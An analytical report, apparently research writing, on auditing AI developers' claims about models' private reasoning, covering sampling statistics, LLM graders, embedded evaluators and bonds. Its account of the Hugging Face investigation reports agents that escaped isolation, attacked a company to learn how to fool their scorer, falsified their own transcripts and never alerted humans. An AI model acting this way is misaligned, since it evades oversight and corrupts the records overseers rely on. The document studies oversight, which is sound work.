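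Models are much cheaper than human reviewers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates each day what share of views went to forbidden content. Replacing human reviewers with a model cut the cost of labeling by about 95%. At that ratio, a model could read all 1,000,000 reasoning records for what it would cost people to read 50,000.

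The gap is probably wider for reasoning records, since a person can judge most images in far less than six minutes. Pinterest's written policy takes up about 3,000 tokens of each request. Sending a rubric of that length with each 2,000-token chain of thought would take 5 billion tokens for the whole log. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, that would cost $10,000, not counting the users' prompts and the answers. The cost of having a model read the log is therefore a minor obstacle compared with the model's mistakes.

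### False positives and how to correct for them

When misconduct is rare, even a careful grader's flags are often false. Dobi and colleagues give the observed rate as *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*), where *θ* is the true rate, *r* is the share of bad items the grader catches and *f* is the share of good items it wrongly flags. If 1 item in 1,000 is bad and the grader wrongly flags 1 good item in 1,000, about half of its flags are false.

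Suppose the log in the running example contains 450 plans and the grader has *r* = 80% and *f* = 0.1%. It would flag 360 real plans and about 1,000 innocent records. This value of *f* is optimistic, because the graders that Mohl and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 3% and 16% of sound transcripts. At 3%, there would be about 30,000 false flags.

Rearranging the relation gives a correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator: *θ* = (observed rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). With 1,360 flags in 1,000,000 records, the estimate is (0.00136 − 0.001)/(0.8 − 0.001), or 4.5 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

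The auditor has to estimate *r* and *f* from a calibration set, which is made up of records that both people and the model have graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. It also shows how to divide the human grading between good and bad examples to make the interval as narrow as possible. In one of the paper's cases, where the outcome was fairly common, about 200 calibration examples gave an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

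An interval that wide can't test a claim about 1 in 10,000. If the false-positive rate *f* were 0.13%, the same 1,360 flags would imply about 75 plans instead of 450, and the developer's claim would be true. To measure a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to within 1 in 10,000, people would have to grade about 384,000 innocent records. For rare misconduct, it is much better to have people check the flags directly. Checking all 1,360 would take 136 hours and, in this example, would find 360 real plans, enough to refute the claim.

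The correction is more useful for common behaviour, such as a model noticing that someone is testing it. Even then, the auditor should measure *r* and *f* again for each model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader's bias can differ widely between models. A developer under audit also has a motive to train its model until a known grader misses the reasoning it is meant to detect, which would make an earlier measurement of *r* too high.

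A rival method, prediction-powered inference, takes the rate of model flags and subtracts the model's average error on the records that people also graded, without using *r* or *f*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples its estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen estimates. Lee and colleagues object that it can be biased when the calibration records come from a different mix than the records under test. An auditor can avoid this by drawing the calibration records from the log itself with the challenge seed, so prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice here.

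### Letting a model read everything

In a two-stage audit, a model grades every record and people grade a random subsample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the missing human verdicts as a problem of incomplete data and fills the gaps with a doubly robust estimator. If the model's own verdict serves as the prediction of the human one, the estimator is:

estimated rate = (1/*N*) × [sum of all model verdicts + sum over the records people read of (human verdict − model verdict)/*π*]

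A verdict is 1 for a plan to mislead and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the chance that the record went to a person. If people read a tenth of the log, each plan they find that the model missed adds ten to the total, and each false flag they find subtracts ten. Bad grading by the model makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average because the auditor set *π* and knows it exactly.

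The saving depends on how well the model predicts human verdicts, which Kim measures with *R*², the squared correlation between the model's ratings and the human verdicts. In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human reviews without a model needs only 65 for the same precision when *R*² is 0.7 and there are 2,000 model ratings. Each additional model rating helps less, and the study would always need at least 200 × (1 − *R*²), or 60, human reviews.

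Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best possible method can at most halve the number of human labels. This is compatible with Kim's larger saving, which requires a better judge. Dorner and colleagues accept that savings can exceed this limit where judging is much easier than the task itself. Spotting an explicit plan in plain text may be such a case.

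The rarity of plans is a bigger problem in the running example. The grader that catches 80% of plans and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent records agrees with people on 99.9% of the log. But so many of its flags are false that *R*² is only about 0.21, and it would save at most a fifth of the human reading. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with people slightly more often but save no reading. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that people can read less, as Dorner and colleagues also show, though developers often cite it in favour of their graders.

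### Rare and clustered misconduct

The auditor gains much more by having people review the records most likely to be bad. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the log into groups and samples some more heavily than others. If the 450 plans are all in a group of 20,000 conversations about savings accounts, 132 random records from that group give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A uniform sample of the whole log would need about 6,700 records for the same chance.

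The auditor can also use the grader's flags to define the strata. Suppose the log contains 60 plans, and the grader flags 48 of them and 1,000 innocent records. People read all 1,048 flagged records and confirm the 48 plans. The claim then fails only if the unflagged records contain at least 52 more. To exclude this at 95% confidence, the auditor can read 88,000 unflagged records chosen at random and pass the developer if they contain at most one plan. The honest developer would pass about 70% of the time, and the audit would take well under half the reading that a uniform sample needs for similar odds. Refuting a false claim is still far less work than confirming a true one.

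Pinterest's system uses a continuous version of this idea. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, and the estimate divides by that chance to correct for the uneven sampling. Dobi and colleagues report that this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as weighting by views alone. A worse risk score made the estimate less precise but did not bias it. Relying too heavily on the score also reduced precision. In their simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few low-scoring violations then received very large weights. Kim would also send more human reviews to the strata where the model predicts people poorly, though this saved at most about 13% over equal sampling in the cases studied.

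The scoring program, like the rubric, has to be fixed before the seed is chosen. Every record also needs some chance of selection, because a developer that knew of an exempt group could hide its worst records there.

Clustering makes it risky to sample in batches. An auditor might prefer to open whole hours of the log, especially if the escrow keys unlock an hour at a time. Twenty-two random hours hold about 30,000 records. If all 450 plans occurred during the same three hours, perhaps because of a faulty update, the auditor would have only a 9% chance of opening at least one of those hours. A sample of 30,000 records drawn individually at random would almost certainly include a plan.

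A uniform sample of reasonable size is unlikely to find a single grave case. If one record in a set of 1,000,000 shows the model planning to sabotage a hospital's software, reading 30,000 records gives a 3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires reading 950,000. Yet *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people now use these models so heavily that events never seen in development are likely to become prominent. Tests before release can also miss rare behaviour. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulations of deployment can estimate how common a behaviour is, but not reliably when it is rare enough.

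An auditor with access to the model itself can estimate rare tendencies more efficiently. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that measuring an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take a million ordinary samples. Its method uses more computing on partly written texts that seem to be heading towards the event, then corrects the estimate for this bias. The method estimates what the model is inclined to do, but cannot show whether a particular conversation took place. To find the hospital record, someone has to search the whole log with a model, or follow up a complaint, an accident or a tip from an employee.

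### Privacy of the opened records

A 3% sample exposes many users. Someone who had 100 conversations that month has a 95% chance that the auditor reads at least one. Because the selection rule is public, a user who kept a receipt with a record's number can work out whether the sample included that record. The developer could also notify everyone affected.

Removing names and account numbers helps protect privacy, although the chain of thought often repeats details from the prompt. The developer would have to hash each passage separately when it commits to the record, because the auditor couldn't otherwise check a redacted copy. The developer also shouldn't choose the redactions alone, because it could hide a plan to mislead and cite privacy as the reason. A third party could redact the records, and the auditor could compare a few of them with the originals on the developer's premises.

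The two-stage audit exposes fewer conversations to people, since a model does most of the reading and can run on the developer's own machines. Pinterest's reviewers see the content without users' identities, and the company keeps the samples in restricted tables with time limits. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) goes further and puts an AI auditor inside a trusted execution environment. The outsider gets an answer with no explanation, so users' words can't leak through one. In the prototype, though, the auditor relies on an outside model such as Gemini or GPT, whose provider would still receive the text. Without an explanation, the outsider also can't tell when the auditor mistakes a plan to "keep the focus on the welcome bonus" for harmless sales advice.

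## Outside investigators with access

A sampled audit depends on the developer sealing its log and on the records being picked at random. The largest published investigation of private reasoning so far had neither safeguard. The outside investigators went to the developer's offices, read what its staff gave them, and published what the developer allowed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, led that investigation and had read private reasoning before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In June, OpenAI let METR see the raw chain of thought of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement for that evaluation and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before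 publication.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

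OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

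A record of the agents' commands would have been enough to show that, but the chains of thought added evidence about motive. The investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the program that scored their tests. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool this program and cared less about stealing the answers.

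Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten results, but only three to six of them actually showed this. None of those agents alerted anyone.

### Who selected the transcripts

OpenAI selected them. The investigators could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

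On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI staff had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full set of message-board entries arrived late on the last day of that visit. The investigators then proposed collecting more data so they could be more confident that they had seen everything relevant. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap in their report, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take substantially longer.

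During the second visit, the investigators found a way to estimate how much relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. The messages and the transcripts were separate datasets, so each message should also have appeared in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could match only three of those 15 to their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited them back to see the rest.

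The investigators therefore received the fuller set on August 15, the fifth of their six days. It contained 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected with a plain text search for the message board's address in ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13. Such a search leaves much less room to select favourable transcripts than letting staff choose what they consider relevant. With the earlier transcripts, the investigators now had about 1,300.

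They drew another 100 messages. This time they found the exact action behind 93, identified the probable author of six more, and failed to trace one. METR estimates that the agents in its set produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The set captures only a little over 90% of that activity, because some transcripts end early and others lost stretches when an agent's computing environment was reset. One failure in 100 rules out only shares below about 95%, at 95% confidence, so "well over 95%" is a best estimate and could be somewhat too high.

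The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had stopped after two visits, they would have treated those passages as accurate. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified passages, and METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its search missed some known cases. All the examples it found were small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

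### An OpenAI model as the reader

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of them, or more than thirty years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI gave them free credits, of which they used about $400,000, and raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher rate, a model could read the running example's 2 billion tokens of reasoning in five minutes.

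Sol was an awkward choice to read the transcripts, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. METR noticed no specific case of lying, but it acknowledges that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception in the analysis, particularly since reading the transcripts might have made collusion with other agents more salient to the model.

The mistakes it did catch were more ordinary. One of the reading agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had given malicious code a harmless description, and the reading agent didn't make clear in its write-up that this was deceptive. The first search for deception also overlooked the falsified passages.

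The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the model had written well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says it had to defer to the model to a substantial extent, and that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help. The amount of reading involved supports the second claim. Having another developer's model read the transcripts too would have been a useful check. OpenAI could have done this without sharing the transcripts by running an open model on its own machines.

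About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI says that after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the model with a different prompt, for example to see whether it would still join the attack if its task were possible.

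### What OpenAI could remove

The agreement allowed the investigators to describe the general scope and terms of their work, and allowed OpenAI to redact any other nonpublic information. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others.

METR states at the top of its report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR saw the text before the cuts, so its statement is better evidence than the same assurance from OpenAI would be. METR could easily strengthen it by publishing a salted hash of the uncut report, so that a court or regulator that later obtains the original can check that it is the same document.

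The agreed scope may have limited the findings more than the redactions did. OpenAI set the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators answered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They did not examine how training produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry were adequate. OpenAI published a separate report on the same day, which METR had not seen in advance and did not verify.

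### Which claims the investigators could support

The investigators contributed most to verifying the claim that the set of transcripts was complete. If OpenAI had withheld an embarrassing transcript, that agent's messages would have had no author in the set, and tracing messages to their authors would probably have revealed some of them, unless OpenAI had removed the messages too. However, OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages, and the test would miss an agent that read the board without writing to it. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, though the investigators believe this was a small minority of the traffic.

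The content claims also have good support where the behaviour was common. When hundreds of agents write that they want to understand the scorer, the conclusion holds even if a reader misjudges some of them. Claims about rare behaviour are harder to support. The investigators found little reasoning about hiding from humans, but METR says its searches could have missed much clearer examples if there were only a few. The running example's claim of fewer than 1 case in 10,000 is also about rare behaviour.

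The investigators relied mainly on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed no sign of redaction, but had no earlier copy to compare the transcripts with. They also checked whether agents had edited their transcripts or deleted messages afterwards, and found only failed attempts. They couldn't rule out that an attempt had succeeded, partly because OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran it.

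Hashing the finished transcripts would not have exposed the falsified passages, because the agents inserted them while the software was writing the transcripts. A developer needs to prevent agents from accessing that software.

The investigators could support half of the provenance claim, because a match between a message on the board and an action in a transcript is good evidence that the transcript came from the run that sent the message. But they depended on OpenAI to say which model had produced the transcript, and could not test the main model's output against the records. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

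They did not test the faithfulness claim. The agents' actions broadly matched the motives they wrote down, which is some evidence for it, but an experiment on the reasoning would have required access to the model.

One critic of the investigation objects that neither METR nor OpenAI can prove that the set of transcripts was complete, that no entry had changed, or that the agents ran the commands shown. The critic argues that the investigators established what probably happened, but that a proper audit trail would have let them verify it. The critic also notes that, under the terms of access, METR received only what OpenAI chose to share.

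The critic is right that there is no proof, and METR concedes most of the specific gaps in its own report. But the tracing test is evidence, and the critic gives it too little weight. To defeat the test, OpenAI would have had to delete matching material from two large datasets within about two weeks, while nine of its researchers were answering the investigators' questions. That seems unlikely, although a reader who already distrusts OpenAI can't rule it out. If OpenAI had been publishing the roots of an append-only log before July, the investigators could have settled much of the matter by checking the transcripts against those roots.

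### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which readers can use to compare an investigation like this with other kinds of audit. Auditors are more confident in their conclusions at each higher level.

An AAL-1, or limited assurance, audit takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors can query several versions of a system, read its chains of thought and switch off the filters that block certain requests and answers. They also see safety documents, records of governance decisions and information about past incidents, and they interview staff.

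An audit at AAL-2, or moderate assurance, lasts for months at least. Auditors get partial access to the system's internals and receive extensive company documents, such as unredacted safety cases (a developer's written arguments that a system is safe). They also do some continuous monitoring. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are for greater confidence, and the highest level is meant to hold up even if a company tries to deceive its auditors.

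The Hugging Face investigation was closest to AAL-1. The investigators read far more internal reasoning than an auditor would get by querying a model from outside, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. But they had only six days on site, couldn't query the main model, and did not assess the company's safeguards. Their work gives limited assurance about one incident and almost none about OpenAI as a whole.

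The levels are also an imperfect guide to whether an auditor can test claims about private reasoning. An auditor at AAL-1 can read the chain of thought that a model produces for the auditor's own prompts. In the savings-account example, this might reveal that the model favours the bank that pays a commission. But the auditor would need access to the log to find out how many of last month's 1,000,000 records contain a plan to mislead, because those records come from other people's conversations.

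### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and promised to put independent evaluators inside his company with the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). According to the paper, tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before release, and how much may depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

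Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. This is a better plan than a general search for problems for testing a claim like "fewer than 1 in 10,000", because both sides have to agree on what would count against the claim.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

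The French technology site Clubic describes more of the terms in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Six METR staff have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. The team works separately from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

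Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged communications and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. Withholding customer data protects users, but it also prevents the check needed in the running example. If the developer in that example set the same terms, METR could probably read the model's reasoning from training, tests and use by staff. It couldn't open the 450 customer records in which the model concealed the commission, so it couldn't correct the developer's count of 60.

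On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations have different access to private reasoning.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. One of the pilot's four questions is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, states that Apollo will receive the results of training runs with "available reasoning traces" and can query intermediate versions of models. The word "available" does not specify how much reasoning OpenAI kept and will provide.

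METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. METR will see records from that run and its monitors, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's own researchers.

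In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. He quotes the terms that Apollo disclosed, under which OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

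UA.News adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, and that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

Mowshowitz is right about the promise, since an employee would not normally work under such restrictions. But OpenAI made two useful concessions. It agreed not to withhold or redact material merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Narrow access can also be enough to check a claim about reasoning. An evaluator with every record from one training run can learn more about that run than an evaluator who can walk around the building but receives only selected files.

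None of these arrangements appears to cover the reasoning behind answers to ordinary customers. Anthropic excludes customer data, and OpenAI says its first assessments focus on training and internal use. Starting there is reasonable, since the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, but it leaves the developers' claims about their public products largely untested.

### The White House accord and Illinois' SB 315

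On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. That wording does not give anyone the right to read an AI system's private reasoning. Each company chooses its auditor and negotiates what the auditor can access.

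The accord is also voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. OpenAI has since said its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If those agreements are enough, a company can satisfy the accord with pilots lasting weeks or months.

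Illinois' SB 315 makes audits a legal requirement, so a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can't simply decline to renew the arrangement, as it could with a voluntary pilot. Whether an audit law helps verify private reasoning depends mainly on what the auditor may demand. An auditor could examine a company's written safety procedures in detail without reading a single chain of thought. For an auditor to test the claim in the running example, the law would have to require the developer to keep its reasoning records and open the ones the auditor selects.

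Lawsuits may also give outsiders access. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to produce documents that it would not volunteer, although this happens long after the event and the public may not see the results.

### Payment, selection and dependence

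METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. The $400,000 in credits paid for the analysis and were not income, so they gave METR little reason to flatter the company. But the work still depended on OpenAI, because the investigators could not have got through the transcripts without the credits and the higher limits.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a more familiar conflict of interest. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company. Accenture is large enough that it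 probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could still endanger a valuable partnership.

Goodfire's ties to OpenAI also complicate its role as an outside investigator. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. Such work may be fine for improving OpenAI's models, but it is weaker evidence for the public.

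Donations can replace a developer's fee, but the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to return. METR is unusually frank about this pressure, which a less careful evaluator might feel but not mention. It says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that during the investigation it was aware that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions.

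Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, while each AI company has so far chosen its own evaluators. AI developers could get closer to the bank model by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the evaluators.

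Evaluators also depend on the company's staff, who know how a dataset was built and what it omits. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to Formosa Deportiva, two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed their account. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators will find it harder to learn which records are missing if employees fear being fired for telling them.

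## Wagers, bonds and prediction markets

Most outsiders will never get an evaluator's access to an AI system's private reasoning, but a developer can still give them evidence by risking money on its claims about that reasoning. If the developer is likely to lose the money on a false claim but not on a true one, its willingness to take the risk is some evidence that the claim is true.

Nobody appears to have tried wagers, bonds or prediction markets on the contents of private reasoning, though people have proposed wagers on reasoning records and markets on what an auditor would find in them. Some networks hold deposits from firms that run AI models and confiscate part of them for wrong results, and Anthropic (2026) publishes hashes of some of its models' conclusions.

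### A bet on 1,000 records

Suppose the developer in the running example offers to pay $1,000,000 if an auditor opens 1,000 records at random and finds a plan to mislead in any of them. If 1 record in 10,000 contains such a plan, the auditor has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of finding at least one, and the expected payment is about $95,000. If 1 record in 1,000 does, the chance is 63.2% and the expected payment is about $632,000.

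Suppose an insurer or a large customer pays a developer a premium of $200,000 for making the offer. A developer with a rate of 1 in 10,000 expects to gain $105,000, while one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 expects to lose $432,000. If developers know their own rates and care only about this money, only the one with the lower rate will accept. The same is true of any premium between $95,000 and $632,000.

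Developers with rates in between are harder to exclude. With a premium of $200,000, a developer would expect to profit at any rate below about 2.2 in 10,000, so some would accept it even though their claim was false. With a premium of $95,000, a developer would break even at 1 in 10,000, so the premium should attract only those whose claim is true. At that premium, the developer in the savings-account example would expect to gain about $37,000 if its log contained 60 plans and to lose about $267,000 if it contained 450.

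The result of the draw is much weaker evidence than the decision to accept. All 1,000 records drawn would be clean 94% of the time if the log contains 60 plans, and 64% of the time if it contains 450. A clean draw therefore multiplies the odds of the honest log over the dishonest one by only about 1.5.

### Other reasons to make the offer

A developer would probably make the offer without a premium, because it wants customers and regulators to believe it. If their belief is worth $50 million to the developer, it will accept an expected loss of $362,000 even with 450 plans in its log. The stake would have to be about $138 million to deter it. With that stake, an honest developer with 60 plans would expect to lose about $8 million.

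A wager works better if the auditor opens more records and a few bad ones don't trigger payment. Suppose the auditor opens 30,000 and the developer pays only if six or more contain a plan to mislead. With 450 such plans in the log, the developer would lose about 99% of the time, so a stake of just over $50 million would be enough. With 60, the developer would lose about 1% of the time, at an expected cost of roughly $500,000. Having people read the sample would cost another $150,000.

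Offers to bet are hard to compare when companies differ in wealth. A company with revenue of $1 billion a month takes in $1 million every 43 minutes and might risk that much for a day's good publicity. A small rival with an equally clean log might refuse the same bet because losing would bankrupt it, so refusal is weak evidence of guilt.

Reputation can matter more than the stake. If an established developer would lose many customers over a confirmed plan to mislead, it already has a strong reason to avoid such a plan, and the wager adds little. A failing company has less reputation to protect and may be unable to pay, so outsiders should insist that a third party hold the money before the draw.

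The most serious problem is the developer's private information. A developer that accepts the bet shows only that it expects to win. It may know that the grader treats "keep the focus on the welcome bonus" as harmless sales talk, or it may have removed the worst records before committing to the log. In either case, it can bet confidently even if it has 450 plans to hide. A wager is therefore most informative when outsiders write the rubric and have separate evidence that the log is complete.

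### Bonds

A bond is money that a developer deposits in advance and forfeits, in whole or in part, if a check finds cheating. The usual condition for deterrence is

*cαS* ≥ Δ

where *c* is the probability of an audit that would expose the cheating, *α* is the share of the stake forfeited, *S* is the stake and Δ is the gain from cheating. The left side is the expected penalty. The 1,000-record wager is a bond of this kind. With 450 plans in the log, *c* is 0.362 and *α* is 1, so a stake of $1,000,000 deters gains of up to $362,000.

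Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, examined bonds in networks such as EigenAI, where independent providers run AI models for customers. A provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered. To deter this, the network reruns randomly chosen queries and confiscates part of the provider's bond, or stake, if it finds cheating. The stake is cryptocurrency that its owner has already pledged to help secure the Ethereum blockchain. Pledging it a second time is called restaking.

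Suppose a provider can save $1,000 a day by substituting a cheaper model. Each day, the network has a 1% chance of catching the substitution, and it confiscates 20% of the provider's stake, *S*, when it does. To deter the provider, the expected daily penalty, 0.01 × 0.2 × *S*, must be at least $1,000, so the stake must be at least $500,000.

Shang and colleagues show that this is too little if the provider stays in the network. A provider that is caught once loses $100,000 and has $400,000 left. The expected penalty for another day of cheating is then $800, while the saving is still $1,000, and each further fine lowers the expected penalty again.

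They correct the condition to

*cαS* ≥ Δ(1 + *δcα*/(1 − *δ*))

where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the provider values the next day's income compared with today's. It depends mostly on the chance that the provider will still be in the network. Dividing both sides by *cα* gives a more intuitive form, *S* ≥ Δ/*cα* + *δ*Δ/(1 − *δ*). The extra term is the value today of everything the provider could save by cheating after the first day. If *δ* is 0.95, this comes to $19,000 and the required stake rises to $519,000. As *δ* approaches 1, the required stake grows without limit.

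The correction may be larger in practice. Shang and colleagues use values of *δ* from 0.92 to 0.98, but they report that 0.5% to 1.5% of providers leave each day. Under their formula, those departure rates imply values of about 0.985 to 0.995. At 0.995, the provider in the example would need a stake of $699,000.

However, their estimates of how much cheating pays on existing networks look too high. They report that a cheating provider could earn 5.4% to 8.2% more than an honest one on EigenAI, with smaller gains on two similar networks, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS. These figures assume a stake only just large enough to satisfy the one-round condition, but the paper gives typical stakes of at least 1,000 times the reward for a round. With a stake that large, even the lowest audit and forfeiture rates listed, 0.5% and 10%, would make the expected penalty at least half a round's reward, while the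 largest saving considered is 40%. Such a stake would also satisfy the corrected condition. The mathematical warning is sound, but these networks may be safer than the paper suggests.

Confiscating the whole stake would solve the problem, because a provider that was caught would also lose its future income. With this penalty, every cheating strategy in the paper's simulations lost heavily. But rerunning a model can produce false alarms, since different hardware may round numbers differently. If the network checks an honest provider with 1% probability each day, and 1% of checks wrongly find cheating, the provider has about a 3.6% chance of losing its stake and future income within a year.

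Reading private reasoning is even less exact. A developer would be foolish to risk its entire bond on an AI grader that sometimes flags records that show no wrongdoing, though it might agree to risk the bond on a human panel's confirmed finding.

Shang and colleagues propose keeping partial forfeiture but checking providers more often after suspicious results, taking a larger share of the stake from providers with a bad history, and holding the stake for a time after a provider asks to leave. In a deliberately harsh simulation, these changes cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%. With the basic forfeiture rate at 20%, the paper's figure for networks like EigenAI, the best steady cheating strategy still earned about 2.9% more than honest behavior, and this gain disappeared only when the rate rose to 30%. The method relies on cheaper models leaving detectable traces, which they did in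 tests on open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers did not test a provider that trained its substitute model to avoid detection.

### Proof of Sampling

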